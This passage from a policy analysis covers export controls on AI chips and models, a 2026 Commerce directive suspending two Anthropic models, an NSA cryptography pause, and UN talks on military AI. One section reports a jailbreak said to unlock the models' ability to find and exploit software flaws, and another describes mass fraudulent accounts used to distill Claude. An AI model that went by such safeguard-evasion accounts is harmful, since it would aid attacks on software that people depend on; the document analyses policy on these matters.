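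| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | Considered case by case from January 2026 |

Encryption companies had to persuade officials to raise the limit on key length, because customers would not accept a weaker product for long. Nvidia, by contrast, could sell chips that fell just below the export limit, and its customers could make up some of the difference by buying more of them, so officials had to revise the rule.

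### The worldwide rule of 2025

Export controls on one country encourage resale through others. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained barred from buying them. Most other countries would each have had a standard quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

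Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Microsoft asked the new administration to lift the quotas on the middle group of countries, where it was building data centres. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted some of its limits tightened.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Industry and a number of foreign governments had asked for this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest controls, mentions protests from companies and from American partners and allies. The rule formally remained in place, unenforced, until November 2026.

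### The H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

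In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20. The government's share of the revenue rose to 25 per cent, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Rules issued in January 2026 required Nvidia to certify that American buyers had enough H200s and limited China to half the quantity sold in the United States. These conditions responded to an argument about supply, but the payment did nothing to make sales safer and gave the government a financial interest in transactions it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

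At the World Economic Forum, Anthropic's Dario Amodei condemned the decision, comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

### Chip sellers against chip buyers

Huang's case against the controls resembles the one that software companies made in the 1990s. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He argued that if Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will write their software for Chinese ones, which will then compete with Nvidia's everywhere. The fall in market share doesn't show that the controls failed, since they were meant to stop some of those sales. His argument about software is stronger, because programmers who have learned one company's tools are reluctant to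 change.

Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap between the two countries' chips. He thinks the United States is "many years ahead" in making chips, and that selling them to China therefore gives away its main advantage. In his view, those chips would help Chinese laboratories build models that threaten American security.

The disagreement reached Congress in 2025 through the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have required companies seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China to certify that they had first met American demand, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. Microsoft supported it publicly. Officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, while Google and Meta took no position, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, which cites a newspaper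 report.

Chips were scarce, and the bill would have given American cloud companies priority in buying them. Another clause would have let "trusted entities" send chips abroad without a licence. This would have made it easier for Microsoft and Amazon to build data centres in other countries, and investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) suggests that it could have given them an advantage over competitors. Microsoft had opposed quotas that would have limited its own foreign data centres, then supported a bill that would have limited Nvidia's sales and exempted companies like itself. Both positions suited its business, though they look inconsistent as views about export controls.

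Nvidia spent $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025 and argued that the GAIN AI Act would distort the world chip market. The bill also had opponents outside the chip industry. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that Washington should concentrate on supplying clean energy for AI and attracting engineers. White House officials, including David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told the bill's sponsor that it would achieve little because the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports.

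Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of its annual defence bill in December 2025, after Huang visited Washington to argue against it. 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* calls this a big win for Nvidia, but says China's restrictions on importing Nvidia chips made the win much less valuable. The White House also had doubts about the act, so it might have failed even without Nvidia's campaign.

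The argument resumed in 2026 over three more bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The first would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales, and the second would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, asked the armed services committees to remove all three from the next defence bill. Anthropic then resigned from the group, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). Congress was still considering stricter chip controls in early December.

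Commercial interest predicts both Anthropic's support for chip controls and Nvidia's opposition to them. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so it loses no customers there because of the controls. They also hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. But Anthropic has taken some risks for its position. Nvidia is one of its major investors, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out, and resigning from a large trade group loses allies. Anthropic's costly refusal to sell to companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party is better evidence of conviction than its support for limits on another company's product.

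The split also lets officials who want tighter chip controls quote companies that openly ask for them. In 1998 David Aaron, the American envoy for cryptography, had to use software companies' complaints to argue for wider controls, although the companies wanted the controls repealed.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without owning them by renting time over the internet on chips in another country's data centre (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). In past opinions, the Bureau had told companies that remote use of software was generally not an export, and a bill to let it regulate remote access was still before Congress.

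A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoided this difficulty by putting the condition on the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H200s, while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites.

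The control also applies if the owner changes how it uses the chips after buying them. Data centres that already provide this much power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

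Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, because the Bureau thinks buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The "trusted entities" clause would have given Microsoft and Amazon a similar advantage, although nothing published shows that they asked for this one. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important issues.

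### Whether China can get equivalent chips

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, argues in an article for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, that American export controls have repeatedly created foreign competitors. He cites machine tools, satellites and drones. After the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own and now sells them widely. Lewis also notes that buyers avoided the 1990s limits on powerful computers by combining chips that fell below the threshold. AI chips can be combined in much the same way, which is why the new rule counts the total computing power in a data centre.

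Lewis's encryption example is weaker. He writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended. Some foreign companies did profit from the controls, but a National Research Council panel in 1996 and the Bureau in 1998 found that American companies still dominated the market. Foreign companies can also replace software more easily than chips. A Swiss company could rebuild the PGP encryption program from a printed book, but a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, which it is not allowed to sell to China.

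The best-known Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips are the Ascend series from Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them inside China. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single middle-group country 50,000 H100s over several years, a quarter of that number, and few countries outside the United States and China had plans on China's scale. Kessler's estimate is now more than a year old and he had a policy to defend, though he also warned against complacency because China was catching up quickly.

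Chinese companies' behaviour is more persuasive, because they have no reason to pay for foreign data centres if chips at home are just as good and plentiful. The Bureau wrote the November 2026 rule to stop them renting restricted chips abroad, so enough of them were doing it to worry officials. This suggests that Chinese chips were still not a full substitute in late 2026, though it does not show how much losing the rented chips would slow Chinese developers.

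Lewis may still be right in the longer run. Every sale Nvidia loses gives a Chinese chipmaker a customer and some money for research. But China had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal several years before 2022, and it restricted imports of Nvidia chips when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Selling more chips might therefore have done less to discourage Chinese chipmakers than Huang suggests.

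### Why the controls moved outside Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement had little part in these decisions, partly because Russia refused to agree to new entries on the Arrangement's control lists after invading Ukraine. It was also poorly suited to organising controls against China because, unlike COCOM, it has no named target.

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales of American chipmaking machines to China, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell some of theirs. American toolmakers complained of lost business, and Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Both introduced their own controls in 2023. The American firms' complaint again supported the case for restricting their foreign competitors, but this time Washington needed the cooperation of only two governments, which regulated most of the competition.

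In September 2024 the United States added an incentive for other countries to match its export controls. Countries that had adopted equivalent controls could receive many advanced items, including chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, without an individual licence. The trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention had created a similar incentive.

The United States needed an agreement even less for finished AI chips, because its foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. The rule of November 2026 kept that power in force worldwide. Acting without an agreement is quick, and Russia cannot veto it. But foreign companies then have no say through their own governments, and one administration can undo what the last one did, as happened to the Diffusion Rule within four months.

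The Wassenaar deadlock also affects controls on AI models. According to SIPRI, the existing lists can already cover a model as "software" or "technology", but usually only if it was specially designed for a controlled item or is needed to make or use one. Most general-purpose models would not meet that test. SIPRI suggests new entries for sensitive applications such as facial recognition. Adding them to the Wassenaar lists would require Russia's consent, so the EU list, which SIPRI mentions as an alternative, is the more realistic route.

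### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls directly to AI models. In a letter to Anthropic, it required a licence before any foreign national could have access to the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although Fable 5 was already on general sale. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

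The reported reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could use a jailbreak to reach the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company's motives are not public, and it could have made the report to gain an advantage over a commercial rival or because it feared being hacked.

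The department used an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It had often sent such letters to chip and equipment makers, usually about certain customers in China. The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
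- The export regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second power applies to specific countries, so it is hard to see how it could justify a ban on access by a Canadian or Japanese user. Mayer Brown also questions what the department counts as an export. The deemed export rule normally covers showing know-how or source code to a foreign national, but someone who types a question into Claude receives an answer and learns nothing about how to build the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A legal technology firm with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

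Anthropic decided that it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was about foreigners but also affected Americans, much as earlier export limits had left many Americans with browsers limited to 40-bit encryption. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check each user's nationality.

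Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company would comply but disagreed, and that it had received only verbal evidence. As far as the company understood, the jailbreak consisted largely of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and a report on the technique showed nothing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could not do. This was the foreign availability argument applied to an American competitor. The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software had raised a similar difficulty, since it also affected work to fix software flaws.

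Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and it had itself predicted that someone would eventually find a much broader one. But outsiders could not check the government's case, because the department never published the letter. Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling the company out because of its dispute with the Department of War. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This view was consistent with its support for controls on chips, though requiring a new law would also have delayed any control on its own products.

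The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

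These conditions resembled the product reviews that the government kept when it relaxed encryption controls in 2000, but they also covered models that Anthropic had not yet made. Ten days before the letter, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their advanced models before release. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and Altman wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. The scheme was probably not entirely voluntary in practice, since a competitor had just lost two products overnight.

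### Accounts, copies and open weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on computers it controlled and customers only sent it requests. Software companies in the 1990s could not have done this. Once someone had copied PGP, neither its author nor the government could take that copy back.

| | Copied program | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the working copy | Each customer | The developer or its cloud supplier | Anyone who downloads it |
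| Can the developer end access? | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Main way round a control | Copying | False accounts, subsidiaries, distillation | None needed |
| Usual treatment in export law | Licence if listed, with exemptions for mass-market products | Remote use not an export | Generally exempt as public domain |

The entry for hosted models describes the Bureau's position before June 2026, which the directive contradicted and the department has not clearly restored.

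Controlling a hosted model depends on knowing who the customer is. OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a newspaper report discussed in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese army, but export law did not stop their subsidiaries from buying access to models. Each developer set its own limits, so Google, for example, allowed customers in Hong Kong while OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access there.

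Customers can also use a model's answers to train a competing one, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account on average, so individual accounts may not have looked unusual. Distillation transfers part of a model's ability without copying its weights, so a rule that controls copies of the weights does not cover it.

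The Atlantic Council compares this with spyware, where sellers open offices in countries with weaker rules. The comparison is useful, but spyware sellers moved to escape their own governments, whereas the AI developers have stayed in the United States and their customers have set up companies elsewhere. Washington can still give orders to the developers, as it did in June, but not to Chinese laboratories that offer competing models. The Atlantic Council concludes that controls on three American companies will achieve little without allies.

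Open weights are the hardest to control. A developer that publishes its weights cannot identify who downloads them, and Wassenaar's exemption for software and technology in the public domain generally applies. Even the Diffusion Rule did not control published weights, and the rule of November 2026 removed the Diffusion Rule's control on closed ones. Export controls therefore fall most heavily on companies that keep their models on their own computers, although these companies are also best able to detect misuse. After the June shutdown, some European lawmakers called American control over access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. A foreign business with the same worry could switch to a model it can download and keep.

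### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the government turned to a form of control that did not involve exports. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the government. On 2 December the NSA and American technology companies announced that some of this cryptography was weaker than believed, and urged a faster move to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

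The next day The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Reuters then reported that Google had paused as well (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering rules that would require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see important findings first, and reduce the help ordinary customers get from AI in looking for weaknesses. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

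The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. It neither confirmed nor denied a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. They defended the research on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

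Altman was more accommodating the following day, saying on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who saw such work and when. His company had little to lose by agreeing, since few customers pay for new ways to break codes. A clearance requirement would do more harm, because the companies employ many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers feared the government would classify their own work and then forbid them to see it.

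The same story reported an estimate that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and a source's complaint that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the pause affected one field of research and the estimate concerns AI models in general. But the complaint does raise the question of foreign availability. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. If those companies are close to the same discoveries, a pause delays the defenders and protects little, but if they are far behind, it gives defenders time to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to do this in their own systems by the middle of 2027.

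The request went further than the NSA's voluntary review of academic papers in the 1980s, which covered publication but not the research itself. The three companies were also in a weaker position to refuse than university mathematicians, who could ignore the NSA with little consequence. The companies sell to the government, and one of them had lost two products because of a Commerce Department letter in June.

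On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping AI companies protect themselves from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, or which part of the government would enforce them.

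## Companies in the talks on military AI, 2013 to 2026

Individual governments made most of the decisions about AI chips, AI models and military contracts. Since 2013 states have also discussed international rules on how militaries may use AI, but companies have been much less involved in those talks than in disputes over exports. AI researchers and company founders campaigned against autonomous weapons between 2015 and 2018. In 2025 the UN invited industry to comment on military AI, and its published report contained a reply from only one company.

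### The talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as landmines and blinding lasers, with a separate protocol for each kind. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts has led the work since 2017. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

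The experts have to settle whether autonomous weapons need new rules and whether those rules should be legally binding. By the end of 2025 they had agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Support was growing for a two-tier scheme that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and restrict the others, but states still disagreed about which weapons belonged in each tier.

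States also argued about definitions, which decide what products a rule would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it, partly because a weapon that injures people or destroys equipment might otherwise escape the rules. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they thought a looser definition could include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, Britain and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

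Missile makers would gain from a narrow definition, much as software companies gained from a higher limit on key length. But Bruun and colleagues attribute the dispute to states' own interests in how far the rules should reach. Armies that already own guided missiles can see the risk of a broad definition without suppliers pointing it out.

Companies seem to have taken little part in these talks. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Bruun and colleagues mention participants from civil society, international organisations and universities, but not from industry. By contrast, the chemical industry had a forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the diplomats negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

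### Two letters and a pledge

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, also signed. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

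The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials. They predicted that if one major power built them, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. They also pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their field. The American chemical industry had similarly worried about its reputation after the Vietnam War.

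In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries wrote to the CCW's members. Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The founders offered their engineers' technical advice and regretted that the expert group's first meeting had been cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions. The letter asked the states to find a way to protect people from the dangers of autonomous weapons. It did not demand a ban, although newspapers reported that it did, and it did not commit the founders' companies to anything.

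In a July 2018 pledge, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and asked governments for laws against them. DeepMind signed as an organisation, as did Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles that had already renounced such weapons in 2014. The largest technology companies did not sign.

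Few of the signatories sold weapons, so they gave up little when they made the promise. Musk signed all three documents, but his company xAI took a Pentagon contract in 2025. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced Project Meridian, an initiative to guide the development of AI-powered autonomous weapons. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) reports that the project's leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons maker Anduril. The project may keep humans in control of attacks, but Musk's role is hard to reconcile with a promise not to support such weapons. Google, which owns DeepMind, dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, and Hassabis helped write its explanation for doing so.

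Nobody could enforce the 2018 pledge. It is good evidence of what AI researchers believed when they had little prospect of military sales, but weak evidence of what companies will do once large contracts are available.

### The US declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 two initiatives outside the UN widened the discussion from autonomous weapons to all military uses of AI. The Dutch government held the first REAIM summit in The Hague, where the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

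States that endorse the American declaration accept, among other things, that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of AI, that armies should test their systems rigorously, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It is not legally binding, and companies cannot join it.

Companies were more visible at the REAIM summits. According to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), industry has taken part from the beginning, alongside states, international organisations, civil society and universities. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, spoke at the first summit. But only states endorsed the summit documents, and the great powers gradually withdrew their support.

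| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

Officials from 85 countries attended the 2026 summit in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The proposed agreement had 20 legally non-binding points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. It placed few demands on companies, since it mainly asked states to work more closely with industry to put the principles into practice.

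*AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the REAIM summits and the American declaration with drawing attention to military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. It adds that neither is a universal process. Any state can take part in the General Assembly's discussions, and the Assembly decides by vote.

### The General Assembly's invitation to industry

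In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to invite comments from civil society, scientists, industry and others.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* covers military AI from design through to sale and procurement, which includes much of what companies do, but it expressly excludes civilian AI. General-purpose models do not fit this division well, because a developer makes most of its decisions about such a model before it knows whether a bank or an army will use it.

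The UN sent its invitations in February 2025. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) contains the replies that arrived by 11 April. They came from 31 states, 12 civil society groups, three research bodies and one company, Microsoft, as well as the EU, the Red Cross and an African human rights commission.

The report does not list any trade association or traditional arms manufacturer, nor does it list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Palantir or Anduril. The United States is also missing from the list of states. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) puts late submissions in its online library, according to its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, so the report may not include every reply.

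Microsoft supported international norms and made a long list of recommendations. The main ones differ in whom they would bind.

| Microsoft's request | Whom it would mainly bind |
|---|---|
| Norms that separate acceptable from unacceptable uses, with monitoring where appropriate | Armies |
| Human judgment and enforceable accountability, particularly when armies use force | Armies |
| Technical standards from design to decommissioning | Developers and armies |
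| International guidelines on collecting, sharing and using data | Developers and armies |
| Flexible, risk-based regulation that encourages innovation | Developers |

Microsoft asked for enforceable accountability in decisions to use force, but it opposed "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements" in regulation. It wanted the international rules to include voluntary industry measures, such as codes of conduct and joint security tests. These proposals are reasonable, and they would also suit a company that sells software to armies. Microsoft did not ask for a treaty, though the UN had excluded from its question the weapons that most treaty proposals concern.

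Other parts of Microsoft's reply reflect its commercial position more clearly. It cited its own product, Security Copilot, as an example of how AI helps defenders. It also warned that military AI could spread uncontrollably, "especially through open-source models". That warning would worry a company that sells access to models on its own computers less than one that publishes its models. The warning may still be correct, since nobody can take back a model once it is published.

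The low response contrasts with the almost 300 comments that the American proposal on intrusion software drew in two months in 2015. That proposal would have required licences for particular products, so companies could work out what they stood to lose. The Secretary-General asked for general views on opportunities and challenges, and no sale depended on the answer. Companies may have stayed silent because they did not care about the outcome, saw no benefit in stating a position, or preferred to speak to their own governments.

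States continued the discussion in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the meeting the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. Industry was the topic of a side event, listed in the United Nations' *Private Actors, Public Stakes* (2026). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy thought the June meeting could lead to a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to make joint rules was a difficulty (GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026)). On 30 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution for further dialogues in 2027 and 2028, when states are due to discuss what they want the process to achieve.

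### A framework for industry

UNIDIR wants companies to accept some responsibilities of their own. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that companies' design choices shape military AI long before anyone uses it, so states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour. UNIDIR has a project to develop one, called the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain.

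A company designing a program that helps officers choose targets could have it display one recommended target, or several with an estimate of how uncertain each one is. The army remains legally responsible for the attack, but the first design makes it easier for a tired officer to approve the program's recommendation. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross told Gault that people tend to trust such systems more when they are tired, stressed or hurried, as soldiers often are. He added that some developers work far from any battlefield and may not realise this.

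A framework for companies could also work where states have failed to agree, because a company could follow it even if its government had refused to sign the REAIM declaration. But a voluntary framework would be as hard to enforce as the 2018 pledge.

Military buyers have more power to enforce good design. In September 2026, SIPRI brought together officials from defence and foreign ministries, industry representatives, academics and other experts to discuss how to include the law of war in the design and procurement of military AI (SIPRI 2026). The institute's project will recommend ways for states to turn their legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry. If an army makes such a standard a condition of purchase, a supplier that ignores it loses the sale. However, armies would have to want the standard, and the Pentagon has been demanding that its suppliers impose fewer restrictions.

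### Regulatory capture

SIPRI's study *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*, published in November 2026, examines the companies involved, their influence and their role in policymaking. In an essay based on the study, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun accept that states need technical advice from industry, because private firms develop much military AI and often maintain it. They warn that this advice can lead to regulatory capture.

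A SIPRI essay argues that formal control over final decisions does not guarantee independent judgment, although many states assume that it protects them. Officials also have to set the terms on which companies take part, and know enough to judge what the companies tell them. The essay calls this "informed authority".

States could lack that authority without any company behaving improperly. If a rule requires armies to test AI systems thoroughly, for example, someone has to define "thoroughly". A company that sells the systems knows which tests it can pass cheaply and which would delay delivery. A defence ministry with its own engineers can question the definition the company proposes, but a small foreign ministry may have to accept it. During the renegotiation of the intrusion software rule, officials could check the companies' complaints against those of independent researchers and the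 Department of Homeland Security. Officials can do little of this checking when companies give their advice in private.

The low number of public replies makes regulatory capture easier. Companies with competing interests often challenge each other's arguments, as Nvidia and its customers did over chip exports, but Microsoft's submission had no rival in the Secretary-General's report. SIPRI's dialogue in September was closed, which may have helped participants speak frankly, but outsiders cannot check what the companies asked for.

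"Industry" also includes companies that don't make AI models. *When algorithms go to war*, a report by the campaign groups PAX and Privacy International, describes large technology companies and arms producers as two sectors that are merging. It includes Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and IBM among the companies driving the change, because their chips and networks support modern warfare. A forum that invites only a few well-known AI developers would miss much of the commercial interest in military AI.

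### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that, at the group's September session, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most participants supported. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had formally asked at least six countries for support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was still trying to reach a consensus.

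The group adopted a weakened report. More than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate a legally binding agreement at the CCW's review conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). By the middle of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

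Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal changed in the final two days. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
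|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

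By 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind.

On 21 November the members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a significant step forward, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement but acknowledged that some would focus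 on its shortcomings, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

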